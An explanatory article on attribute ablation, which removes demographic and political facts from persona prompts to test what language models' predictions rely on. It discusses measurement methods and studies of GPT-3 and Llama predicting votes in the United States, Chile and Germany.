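# Removing demographic and political attributes from prompts to test what a language model's predictions rely on

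## What it means to remove an attribute from a prompt, and how the effect is measured

Attribute ablation tests which facts about a person a language model uses to make predictions about them. A researcher deletes one or more attributes (stated facts such as age, religion or party) from a prompt describing someone, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. "Ablation" is the usual word in machine learning for removing part of a system to see what stops working.

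Most of these experiments use persona prompts, which describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person or on the person's behalf. Here is an invented one:

> You are a 58-year-old white woman living in rural Ohio. You finished high school and you attend church every week. You describe yourself as conservative. You feel close to the Republican Party. Which party's candidate did you vote for in the last presidential election?

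And here is the same prompt without the sentence about party:

> You are a 58-year-old white woman living in rural Ohio. You finished high school and you attend church every week. You describe yourself as conservative. Which party's candidate did you vote for in the last presidential election?

Suppose the model answers "Republican" both times. Party may still have played a part in the prediction, because the prompt contains the word "conservative" and mentions weekly churchgoing, and a model can infer party from either. Such information is a proxy for the deleted attribute. Researchers want to measure the model's reliance on party, meaning how much its output would differ if it did not have that information in any form. Deleting one sentence does not fully measure this, because the proxies remain.

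People run the test for several reasons. Race, religion, sex and political opinion are sensitive characteristics with special protection in law or ethics, and an employer who screens applicants with a model needs to know whether the model's recommendations depend on any of them. A model that can infer someone's politics from other facts can also be used for profiling. Pollsters and market researchers have begun to use synthetic respondents, which are models that answer surveys in place of people, and these misrepresent a group if their answers are based on a stereotype of it. The test also matters for data protection, because if a prediction is just as good without a person's religion, the person didn't need to disclose it.

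### Which attributes to take out

The Ohio example is a leave-one-out test, which removes one attribute and keeps all the others. A single-attribute test keeps only one attribute, such as the woman's party. A block ablation removes a set of related attributes together, such as all the political ones. A cumulative ablation removes attributes one after another without putting the earlier ones back. A swap test replaces the woman's party, or her whole profile, with another person's.

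Published labels do not always match these definitions. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) describe an analysis in *PERSONA*, a collection of 1,586 synthetic Americans, as "leave one out", but it adds an attribute instead of removing one. For each attribute, they built 40 personas from three other facts, made a copy of each with the attribute as a fourth, and compared the model's judgements across each pair on 20 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and concluded that no single attribute overpowered the persona. An attribute makes up a much larger share of a four-fact persona than of a thirty-fact profile, so the result is not directly comparable with a true leave-one-out test.

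Studies that test whole groups of attributes can also either remove a group or supply it alone. *PHORECAST* (2025), a study of how people respond to public health messages, gave its best model one group at a time. The model predicted people's opinions with 77.71% accuracy from personality information alone and 74.89% from demographic information alone. These accuracies are close, but they don't show whether the two groups carry the same information. Finding out would also require the model's accuracy with both groups in the prompt and with neither. The study also masked individual attributes within a group, such as religion or race.

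### What to put in the gap

A researcher can remove an attribute from a prompt by deleting its sentence, writing "unknown" in its place, or substituting another value. Each method changes what the model is asked to predict. If the prompt describes a woman and the sentence about her party is deleted, the model predicts her vote without being told her party. Writing "Party: unknown" implies that party matters and that someone failed to record it. Substituting "You feel close to the Democratic Party" makes her a different and rather unusual person.

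Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared deletion with a placeholder. They built personas of 31 attributes from real participants in the European Social Survey and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions for each. For every question, they withheld the three attributes that best predicted the model's answers, either by deleting the lines or by replacing the values with "Not Recorded". Only deletion shortens the prompt, so a large gap between the two versions would have pointed to length as the cause. The gap was small: the variation in answers that the attributes could predict fell to 53.7% of its original size after deletion and to 51.1% with the placeholder. This suggests that prompt length had little effect, but the result comes from one model, and most of the withheld attributes were personal values such as caring for nature. A placeholder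 for religion may well give the model a stronger hint than a placeholder for one of these values.

An attribute can affect a model's answers even when the prompt omits it. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) shows that changing one attribute in a prompt can also shift choices associated with another attribute that the prompt leaves unspecified. If a researcher changes "woman" to "man" in a prompt that doesn't mention political party, the model may answer as though the party had changed too, and the researcher would then attribute the whole difference to sex.

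Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models all work by withholding parts of the input. They traced the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that one. They also proved that only one way of removing a feature respects both the laws of probability and the data. That way is to average the model's predictions over every value the missing feature could have, weighting each value by its probability given the remaining features. For the woman in Ohio, that means running the prompt once with each party and giving the Republican version most of the weight, because most people who fit the rest of her description lean Republican. Deleting the sentence about her party leaves this averaging to the language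 model, which may not do it well.

Some researchers reject those weights and instead fill in the missing attribute from the population at large, ignoring the rest of the profile. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Its example is a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, trained without body mass index. Under the population-wide convention, body mass index gets no credit for the predictions, which is correct in the sense that the model never uses it. Under the conditional convention, it does get credit, because it correlates with features the model uses. The paper points out that an audited model can therefore depend, through such correlations, on a sensitive feature that its builders deliberately left out. Deleting the line about religion from a prompt tests whether the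 model uses that line, which is a separate question from whether its predictions carry information about religion.

Substitution can also mislead, because it can create combinations of attributes the model has rarely or never seen. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, criticized the common practice of measuring a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the people in a dataset. Shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men, and since it has seen no such cases, it has to extrapolate. In their simulations, two strongly correlated features came out as more important than three others with the same true weight when the model was a random forest or a neural network; a linear model ranked them correctly. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) continues the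 debate, adding the example of retired children and proposing ways to restrict the shuffling. A swap test that changes party but keeps the word "conservative" has a mild form of this problem. Conservative Democrats exist, but the test partly measures how the model handles a description whose party and ideology don't usually go together.

Deletion is generally open to the same objection, according to Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a researcher replaces words with a placeholder symbol that never occurred in training, the model's response to the symbol depends more on its random starting weights and its design than on anything it learned. They accept that the edit causes the change in a given trained model's output, but they object that readers take the result as evidence of what the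 model learned from data, which it may not be. Their remedy is to include inputs with words randomly removed in training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. PHORECAST did something similar by training its model on randomly incomplete profiles. The objection seems weaker for an off-the-shelf language model given a persona prompt, because a description with one sentence removed is still ordinary English. It applies more strongly to lines that read "Not Recorded".

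### Scoring a removal when attributes overlap

Write v(S) for the score that a model reaches when the prompt contains the set S of attributes. The score might be the share of votes that the model predicts correctly. "All" stands for the full set and "none" for a prompt with no attributes. The two simplest measures for an attribute i are then:

leave-one-out loss of i = v(all) − v(all without i)

single-attribute gain of i = v(i alone) − v(none)

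The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff fairly among players, covers the ground between them. Start with an empty prompt, add the attributes one at a time in some order, and note how much the score rises when i comes in. Do this for every possible order and take the average. With n attributes there are n! orders, so that

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(attributes before i, plus i) − v(attributes before i)]

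An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A model predicts which of two candidates people voted for. With no attributes in the prompt, it is right half the time, so v(none) = 0.50. The value of v rises to 0.85 with party alone, 0.80 with ideology alone, and 0.87 with both.

| Measure | Party | Ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out loss | 0.87 − 0.80 = 0.07 | 0.87 − 0.85 = 0.02 |
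| Single-attribute gain | 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Shapley value | (0.35 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.21 | (0.30 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.16 |

The leave-one-out losses are small for both attributes, but removing both together loses 0.37, which is everything the model gained from knowing about the voters. This happens because most people who call themselves conservative also feel close to the Republicans, so whichever fact stays in the prompt provides most of the information the other would. Covert and colleagues warn more generally that removing features one at a time can leave a whole group of correlated features with scores near zero, even when the group as a whole is important. Removing correlated features singly therefore tends to hide their importance, whereas shuffling their values tends to exaggerate it.

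The single-attribute gains have the opposite problem. They add up to 0.65, well over the total gain of 0.37, because both include the overlap. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, v(all) − v(none), which is the main reason they are popular. Here they are 0.21 and 0.16.

Cumulative ablation removes attributes one after another in a single order, and the measured effect of each attribute can depend as much on that order as on the attribute. Removing party first lowers accuracy from 0.87 to 0.80, a loss of 0.07, and then removing ideology lowers it to 0.50, a loss of 0.30. In the reverse order, removing ideology lowers accuracy by 0.02, and then removing party lowers it by 0.35.

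Attributes can also complement each other. Suppose a model has to predict whether someone may vote, and only adult citizens may. Age and citizenship together determine the answer, but either one alone is of limited use. The leave-one-out losses can then add up to more than the loss from removing both, so a leave-one-out figure, small or large, is not enough to show how much the model relies on an attribute without at least one block ablation.

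Statisticians who leave out a variable usually fit the model again without it, and Hooker and Mentch recommend this over shuffling the variable's values. Researchers can do the same with a fine-tuned language model, one trained further on examples of the task. A zero-shot model is used as released, so its weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. Suchecki and Florès found that such a model still compensates for a missing attribute. The 28 attributes that remained after the deletion predicted more of the variation in the new answers (0.230, on a scale where 1 is the variance among real respondents) than the same 28 had predicted when the model saw the full persona (0.184). In an earlier run they had withheld only the strongest attribute for each question, and in 13 of 15 questions the second-strongest became the leading predictor. They add that this describes the model's behaviour and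 does not reveal the computation inside it.

Shapley values would deal with overlap between attributes more evenly, but they require far more prompts. With 31 attributes, a leave-one-out test takes 32 prompts per person and question, while an exact Shapley calculation takes one for every subset of attributes, or more than two billion. Suchecki and Florès avoided this by fitting a regression to the model's answers and calculating Shapley values on it, removing attributes from the regression instead of the prompts. This takes far less computation, but it measures which attributes are associated with the answers, and they ran the deletion experiment because association does not show that the model uses an attribute. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes a further trade-off caused by random variation in a model's output. Reusing one stored answer per prompt keeps the values adding up exactly but makes the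 model look steadier than it is. Sampling each prompt repeatedly gives a better estimate of the model's average behaviour, but the values no longer add up exactly.

### Accuracy loss and flip rate

Accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change. The flip rate measures the share of predictions that change when an attribute is removed. Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of 100 people and gets 70 right. When a researcher removes religion from the prompts, ten predictions go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right. The model still gets 70 right, so the accuracy loss is zero, but the flip rate is 20%.

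For a pollster who wants only a national total, the net change of zero may be the relevant number. For an audit of hiring decisions it is nearly useless, since the ten people who lost out may all belong to one religious minority. Covert and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, between methods that compare a model's predictions on the reduced input with the true labels and methods that compare them with the model's own predictions on the full input. The flip rate is of the second kind and doesn't require true labels, so it can be used where no right answer exists, for example when a model recommends one of two equally qualified candidates.

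Comparing flip rates between models that differ in accuracy requires care, because a prediction that is right both before and after the removal cannot have flipped. The flip rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. A model that is 95% accurate with and without religion can flip at most 10% of the time, however much it relies on religion. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies how the order of answer options affects multiple-choice tests, makes a similar point about its own flip rate, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers but is still limited by accuracy. A flip rate also misses changes in probability that are too small to change the prediction. If removing party lowers the model's probability of a Republican vote from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction is the same and no flip is counted. The change in probability is the better measure when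 researchers have access to the probabilities.

### Telling an effect from noise

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, because most systems choose their words partly at random. Some answers would therefore change even if nothing were removed. In the experiment by Suchecki and Florès, 29.5% of answers differed between identical calls, compared with 52.9% after deletion and 54.3% with the placeholder. The excess of 23 to 25 percentage points reflects the effect better than the raw figures do, but only roughly, because some of the answers that the removal changed would have changed by chance anyway.

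*AutoOnboarder* (2026), which tests language-model agents that fill in and submit forms, reports that the variance in the overall score understates how many cases change between repeated runs. Three repeats of its onboarding procedure produced agents that submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 forms they should have submitted. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared repeating prompts unchanged with reordering their answer options. Reordering changed answers clearly more often than repetition for only one model, gpt-6-luna. Without the unchanged repeats, a researcher would have mistaken ordinary variation between runs for an effect of option order.

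Repeated runs are not enough, because models also react to edits that carry no relevant information. Deleting a sentence, for example, shortens the prompt and shifts the text after it. The usual control is to delete or add a sentence that should make no difference and count how many predictions change. *Principled Personas* (2025) states the underlying principle that attributes irrelevant to a task, such as a first name in a mathematics problem, should not affect performance. Such a sentence is hard to find for political predictions, because seemingly neutral details, such as driving a pickup truck in the United States, can be correlated with political views.

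The choice of control can determine whether an edit appears to have an effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) re-examined a finding that changes to a patient's gender and to writing style sway language models more than human experts in decisions about treatment. For each edit, the study made a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text, and it also tried adding a fixed sentence. Swapping or removing gender had no effect distinguishable from paraphrasing, on any task, for either of the two models. When the study compared the edits with random variation alone, using ten samples per prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared against the paraphrase baseline.

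## GPT-3 and the 2016 US presidential vote

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first attribute ablations on a language model, in about a page of its *Supplementary Materials*. The study tested whether a language model could stand in for American survey respondents. The researchers gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real people who had answered the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and compared the model's predictions with the votes those people had reported.

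OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and newer models replaced it long ago, so the results are weak evidence of what models can do now. Later vote studies still use the same design. They build profiles from survey answers, delete the political parts and count how many votes the model still predicts correctly.

### Building and scoring the backstories

Argyle and colleagues turned each person's survey answers into a "backstory" of up to ten first-person sentences, always in the same order. These are the sentences for one respondent from 2016:

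| Attribute | Sentence in the backstory |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | "Racially, I am white." |
| Discussing politics | "I like to discuss politics with my family and friends." |
| Ideology | "Ideologically, I am slightly conservative." |
| Party identification | "Politically, I am a weak Republican." |
| Church attendance | "I do not attend church." |
| Age | "I am 26 years old." |
| Gender | "I am a man." |
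| Political interest | "I am very interested in politics." |
| Patriotism | "It makes me feel extremely good to see the American flag." |
| State | "I am from Arkansas." |

The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for". GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the researchers read those probabilities directly instead of having it write an answer. This avoided most of the random variation between runs that complicates other ablations.

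Several tokens can point to the same candidate, so they added the probabilities up. The Trump set contained "Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and "conservative". The Clinton set contained "Clinton", "Hillary", "Rodham", "senator", "Democrat", "Democratic" and "liberal". Both sets included variants in capitals and lower case, and the researchers ignored all other tokens. If T and C are the two totals, then

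probability of a Trump vote = T / (T + C)

Suppose the Trump tokens have a total probability of 0.36 and the Clinton tokens 0.12, with the rest spread over words such as "the". The probability of a Trump vote is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. For the man from Arkansas, the real figure was 77%.

Some of the counted words can also appear in the backstory. A prompt that contains "Republican" may raise the probability of "Republican" partly because language models tend to repeat words. This would make the party sentence look somewhat more useful than it is.

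The study counted a probability above 0.50 as a vote for Trump and anything lower as a vote for Clinton. It then measured "proportion agreement", the share of people whose predicted vote matched the one they reported. With the full backstory, this was 0.87 for the 2016 election, 0.85 for 2012 and 0.89 for 2020. GPT-3 slightly underestimated Trump's support in 2016. Its average probability of a Trump vote was 0.432, while 0.477 of the respondents who chose one of the two main candidates had voted for him.

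If a respondent hadn't answered a question, the backstory had no sentence for it, so deleting ideology changes nothing for a person who never stated one. In the 2016 survey, 22.7% of respondents had no usable answer on ideology, compared with 0.5% for party. The share without an ideology answer was probably lower among voters, but the gap still makes ideology look less important than party when each is removed from everyone's prompt.

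### Removing the elements

The ablation used 23 versions of the 2016 backstory. One was complete, one was empty, ten each left out one attribute (leave-one-out tests), and ten each had only one sentence, giving a single attribute (single-attribute tests). The last version left out both party and ideology, a small block ablation. The supplement shows the scores in a bar chart without printed values and describes the main patterns in words.

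The score for the empty backstory can still be calculated. Every respondent gets the same prompt and therefore the same predicted vote, so the agreement equals the vote share of whichever candidate GPT-3 predicts, about 0.48 for Trump or 0.52 for Clinton. The full backstory therefore adds at least 35 percentage points.

No single sentence in the prompt accounted for all of GPT-3's predictions. Argyle and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 combines several facts about a person into one prediction. The result rules out the simplest alternative, that the model uses only the party sentence and ignores the other nine, but it doesn't show how the model combines the facts. A model that followed party whenever the party sentence named one, and otherwise used race or ideology, would produce the same pattern.

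GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology, but party was the better predictor. Because the two overlap, tests that remove only one understate how much the model relied on each. Removing both shows how much the model depended on explicit political labels, and later researchers had more reason to copy this test than any other part of the design.

Some sentences in the prompt, such as those giving state of residence and political interest, made the predictions slightly worse, according to the supplement. A conventional statistical model fitted to data on voters can learn to give a useless variable almost no weight, but the researchers used GPT-3 zero-shot, so it could not make this adjustment. Whatever it had absorbed about people from Arkansas, for example, affected the prediction whether or not it helped. The researchers did not try to optimize the wording or the choice of elements,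 so a different sentence about the state might have avoided the problem.

Without party and ideology, the eight remaining sentences together gave better accuracy than any single element did. The supplement describes these eight as demographic, but political interest, discussing politics and feelings about the flag are attitudes or habits. Feelings about the flag are also a fairly good proxy for the vote. In the same survey, their association with the 2016 vote was 0.25 on Cramer's V, a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), compared with 0.17 for race. So this version shows how accurately GPT-3 predicted the vote without political labels, but not how accurately it could do so from demographics alone.

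The phrase "any single element" is also surprising, because it includes party. If it is meant literally, GPT-3 predicted votes better from race, age, churchgoing and the rest than from a sentence such as "Politically, I am a weak Republican." The survey evidence below shows that this isn't true of real votes. A likely explanation is that GPT-3 made poor use of very short prompts. The 0.50 cut-off makes this worse. For example, the gender sentence has only two versions, and if both leave the probability on the same side of 0.50, the score is the same as for the empty backstory, even if the probabilities for men and women differ substantially. The single-attribute scores therefore partly measure how far GPT-3's general lean was from the cut-off.

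### Strong partisans and independents

The study also reported the full-backstory results by group, which is another way to see how much the predictions depended on party. The table shows the 2016 figures, including Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Group | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Independents who lean to a party | 0.87 | 0.74 |
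| Weak partisans | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Independents with no lean | 0.62 | 0.25 |

For someone with no lean, the party sentence reads "Politically, I am an independent." The sentence is still in the prompt but no longer indicates a candidate, so GPT-3 has to rely on the other nine sentences. Agreement then falls to 0.62, not far above that for the empty backstory. In 2020 it was close to chance, at 0.53 with a kappa of 0.02.

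The gap between 0.97 and 0.62 doesn't measure the effect of the party sentence alone, because the groups contain different people. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents should be especially hard to predict because they are the most conflicted about the two parties and the least interested in politics. Comparing predictions for the same strong partisans with and without the party sentence would separate the two explanations. The ablation did remove the sentence, but the supplement reports the result only for the whole sample.

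Kappa matters more for some other groups. Agreement was 0.95 for liberals and 0.96 for Black respondents, but the kappas were 0.25 and 0.51. Almost everyone in these groups voted for Clinton, so a rule that always predicted Clinton would have had nearly the same agreement. Removing party from the prompts for such a group could cause almost no loss of accuracy because the votes vary so little.

### How well demographics predict real votes

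Whether 0.87 is impressive depends on how predictable voters are. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, measured this with the same survey series, from 1952 to 2020. For each election, they fitted random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to 80% of the respondents and tested them on the remaining 20%.

Random forests using five demographic variables (age, gender, race, education and income) correctly predicted only 63.9% of votes for the two main parties, averaged over all the elections. Logistic regression did about as well, at 64.5%. Adding religion, church attendance, region, marital status, home ownership and a few other variables raised the random forests' accuracy to 67.4%. Accuracy did not rise significantly over the seven decades, despite the common belief that American demographic groups have sorted themselves into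 opposing camps.

Adding party identification to the five demographic variables made predictions of Americans' votes much more accurate. Since 1996, the six variables together have generally predicted at least 90% of votes. Party also improved on demographics more than self-described ideology did, as it did with GPT-3.

Compared with these figures, GPT-3's 0.87 is a good result for a model that had seen none of the respondents' votes, but most of it could come from party alone. It is slightly below what a conventional model achieves with party and five demographic facts, though the comparison is rough because the GPT-3 backstories included ideology and feelings about the flag but left out education and income. Still, high overall agreement is weak evidence that a model has learned how age, race or religion shapes a vote. Only the versions of the prompt without party and ideology test that,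 and they should be judged against a baseline of about two-thirds correct, perhaps somewhat higher because they still include feelings about the flag and two questions about political engagement.

The benchmark also helps correct a common misreading of ablations, that a small loss of accuracy means the model ignores the removed attribute. If removing religion from a prompt barely changes accuracy, the model may be ignoring religion, or religion may add little once party is known. Kim and Zilinsky found that race and gender had significant associations with the vote for decades while adding little to overall accuracy. For most demographic attributes, removing one should reduce a well-informed model's accuracy only slightly.

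### From the model to the voters

Argyle and colleagues wrote that their ablation suggests which variables researchers should include in studies of how Americans vote. They added that a researcher could have learned this from GPT-3 alone, with no human data for comparison, but that researchers must first establish that the model reproduces human patterns on the topic. They also saw this as a way to plan studies, such as by choosing which questions to pilot.

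This ablation needs human data as well as GPT-3, because each bar shows the share of real votes that GPT-3 predicted correctly. Without the votes, a researcher could only observe how much the predictions changed when a sentence was removed, and those changes could come from GPT-3's errors. For example, if GPT-3 had greatly exaggerated churchgoers' tendency to vote Republican, removing the sentence about church attendance would have changed many predictions, and church attendance would have looked like a variable worth studying.

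If adding people's party to the prompt raises GPT-3's agreement with their real votes, then party very probably carries information about those votes, since an irrelevant fact would be unlikely to improve accuracy. The exception is a sentence that pushes everyone's probability the same way and happens to correct the model's general lean. But an attribute that doesn't improve the predictions may still carry information about votes. State of residence, for example, slightly hurt GPT-3's predictions. A political scientist who dropped state from a survey for that reason would be mistaking a weakness of the model for a fact about voters.

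In another experiment in the same article, Argyle and colleagues compared the association between real respondents' answers to each pair of survey items with the association between their real answers to one item and GPT-3's predictions of the other. The prompts were written as interviews and included the respondent's answers to all the other items. For the 2016 vote, the two strongest associations were in the same order in both sets. Party had a Cramer's V of 0.47 among respondents and 0.37 with GPT-3's predictions, and ideology had 0.40 and 0.28. The order of weaker associations sometimes differed. Among respondents, race was more strongly associated with the vote (0.17) than discussing politics was (0.11), but with GPT-3's predictions, race had 0.11 and discussing politics 0.20. A researcher who chose variables by the model's associations would have ranked discussing politics above race.

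That experiment also shows that the results depend heavily on the form of the question. The interview offered "someone else" as a third answer, and GPT-3 gave that answer for about half of the voters, though only about a tenth had voted that way. The main study scored only two candidates, so this tendency could not appear.

A more basic limit is that the ablation ranked only the ten variables that the researchers had picked from earlier research on voting, so it could not show whether anything else mattered to voters. The backstory did not include education, for example. Kim and Zilinsky found that education's influence on the vote had grown in recent years, which a researcher planning a study of the 2016 election would have wanted to know.

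A further step, from prediction to cause, is harder still. Someone might read the bar for party as showing how much party loyalty drives people's votes. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, explain why experiments on simulated people don't support this kind of conclusion. Let Y be the vote, A the attribute that the researcher varies, L the other attributes in the prompt, and X everything about the person that the prompt leaves unstated. The model's average answer is then

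E[Y | A, L] = the sum, over all X, of E[Y | A, X, L] × P(X | A, L)

In a randomized experiment on people, the last term would be P(X | L), because assigning someone to a condition at random doesn't change who they already are. In the model it is P(X | A, L), because the model infers the unstated traits from the whole prompt. Changing "strong Democrat" to "strong Republican" therefore also changes the person's likely religion, income and view of abortion, and all of these changes affect the predicted vote. This is harmless and even useful for prediction, but it means the difference between the two predicted votes is not the effect of party.

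Lin and colleagues propose testing for this problem by asking the simulated person about something the change could not affect, such as race, and checking whether the answers differ between conditions. The answers did differ in several major families of models. Adding relevant background facts to the prompt reduced the bias substantially, while less relevant facts had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse. A ten-sentence backstory is therefore less prone to this bias than a one-sentence backstory, but only to the extent that the other nine sentences give relevant facts.

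To test whether claims about GPT-3's predictions extend to voters, the natural approach is to fit a statistical baseline to real votes with and without each attribute and compare the losses with GPT-3's. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) reports a roughly similar test, in which shuffling party identification among respondents lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression by about 0.31, around four times as much as shuffling age, the next most important variable. Shuffling can exaggerate the importance of correlated variables, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) formalizes a related requirement for experiments. Its framework for replacing people's responses with a model's relies on a sample in which researchers observe both. Claims about causes would also need evidence from experiments on people or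 from events that changed one attribute and left the rest alone.

The ranking would also need to hold across different models and prompts. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated the interview experiment on 500 of the ANES respondents with 66 combinations of model, settings, prompt style and background information. The correlation between human and simulated associations was 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data and ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 combinations that gave enough usable answers. Some of the other combinations failed because the newer models refused to predict a person's race, age or gender, which GPT-3 had done readily.

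One of Cummins's choices amounts to a block ablation, because half of the prompt designs left out party, ideology and the other explicitly political or attitudinal answers. Five of the ten best combinations used these reduced prompts. The score measured the match between whole patterns of association, so this result does not show that party is unimportant for predicting votes. But it does show that a researcher using only one model and one prompt could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about which background facts a simulation needs.

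Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) have since taken a stricter position. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, they ask researchers to state what they want to draw conclusions about and to validate the model in every study that uses one. They warn that success on one task does not carry over to another, even a similar one, and that companies change or withdraw models at will. By that standard, the 2016 ablation is evidence only about GPT-3 and one election, and anyone who wants to use a newer model to decide what to ask voters first has to check its predictions against voters' actual answers.

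## Removing political variables in Chile, the United States and Germany

When a model predicts votes less accurately without political information, the remaining facts may be too weak for any method to predict the votes well, or the model may be using those facts badly. The GPT-3 ablation could not separate these explanations because it covered one country and included no conventional model fitted to the same voters. In 2025, one study ran the same ablation in two countries, and another fitted statistical baselines to the same survey.

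### One model, two electorates

*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) compared how well language models predict the survey answers of Americans and Chileans. The American data came from the ANES and the Chilean data from surveys by the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a research institute. Cleaning the data to match the Chilean survey cut the American sample from more than 8,000 people to 660.

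In five tasks, the models predicted votes in the 2020 US presidential election, the 2021 Chilean presidential runoff and Chile's 2022 referendum on a new constitution, as well as opinions on abortion in both countries. The prompts, written in English, described the person, gave five worked examples and asked the model to reason before answering. Of the four models used as released (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral and Llama-13B), Llama-13B did best overall, and the researchers ran the ablation only on that model.

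The prompts contained three political attributes: ideology, party sympathy and interest in politics. The table shows Llama's accuracy with different sets of attributes.

| Attributes in the prompt | US president | Chile president | US abortion | Chile abortion | Chile referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Only political | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
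| All but political | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| All but ideology | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| All but party | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| All but political interest | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| All but religion | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

With political attributes alone, Llama predicted 87% of American presidential votes, almost as many as with the full profile. With the same attributes, it scored less than 60% on the Chilean tasks. Removing all political attributes shrank the gap in accuracy between the two countries on the presidential vote from 19 points to about 6 according to the study's text, or 7 according to the rounded figures in its table. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that language models need political variables to predict well, except in Chile, which they call a less politicized society.

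The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score cannot fall much below what simple guessing achieves. Chileans elected Gabriel Boric with 56% of the vote and rejected the draft constitution with 62%. If the survey respondents split the same way, always guessing the winning side would have beaten Llama without political attributes on both tasks. Llama's accuracy therefore had little room to fall in Chile and much more in the United States. The gap would shrink as both scores approached the level of guessing, whatever had caused it.

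The countries also differ much more clearly on presidential votes than on abortion. Adding the non-political attributes to the political ones raised accuracy by only one point for the US presidential vote but by ten for the Chilean one. For abortion, it raised accuracy by eight points in both countries. Political attributes therefore dominate the American results partly because of the question asked, since few things are easier to predict from someone's party and ideology than their vote in a partisan election.

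Removing attributes also had an effect that accuracy does not show. The study measured how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched the real one within demographic groups, where 1 is a perfect match. For the US presidential vote, this similarity fell from 0.92 with the full profile to 0.80 with only political attributes, although accuracy hardly changed. The non-political attributes therefore affected the predictions, but they changed the direction of errors within groups more than the number of errors.

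### Ideology without a substitute

The countries differ in a way that is visible when the variables are removed one at a time but not when they are removed together. For the US presidential vote, removing ideology lowered performance by 5 points, party by 3 and political interest by 1. Removing all three lowered it by 27. As with GPT-3, party and ideology could largely substitute for each other.

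In Chile, removing ideology alone lowered the score on the presidential vote by 16 points, slightly more than removing the whole political block. Removing party lowered it by only 2 points. On the referendum, the score fell by 16 points without ideology and by 14 without the block. The same full prompt scored 0.65 on the referendum in the study's main results and 0.63 in the ablation, so small differences mean little, but a loss of 16 points is much larger than that gap.

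"Less politicized" is therefore a poor description of the Chilean result. Llama's predictions of the Chilean presidential vote depended more visibly on a person's stated ideology than its predictions of the American one did. In Chile, no second attribute could make up for missing ideology. One likely reason is that fewer Chileans identify with a party. Abeliuk and colleagues cite research on the decline of partisanship in Chile, and a profile that says a person sympathizes with no party does not indicate whether they are on the left or the right. But the results would be the same if most respondents had named a party and Llama had lacked information about what Chilean parties stand for.

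### What Llama doesn't know about Chile

A language model has probably learned less about other countries than about the United States. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) used GPT-3.5 to predict the votes of respondents to a German survey and discussed why results from the United States might not carry over. They note that more than half of the content on the internet is in English and less than 5% is in German, so a model has been trained on far less of what Germans write about their own politics. It may also apply American conflicts to countries where people divide along other lines.

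Von der Heyde and colleagues also give reasons why the votes themselves can be harder to predict. With more parties, a guess is less likely to be right, voters can combine positions in more ways, and some vote tactically for a party that isn't their favorite. GPT-3.5 captured the votes of typical groups such as partisans but missed much of what influenced other voters, and it overestimated the vote for the Greens and the Left party. The researchers were testing whether the American findings generalize and did not try to establish which of these reasons was responsible.

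The number of options cannot explain the gap for the Chilean presidency, since the runoff had two candidates. Abeliuk and colleagues favor the explanation that the models know less about Chile. Their main evidence comes from a random forest, which they trained on each dataset and tested on the same people to estimate the highest accuracy that the attributes allow. It reached 0.92 for the American presidential vote and 0.90 for the Chilean one. Llama achieved 96% of that limit in the United States and 77% in Chile, so they attribute the difference to the model.

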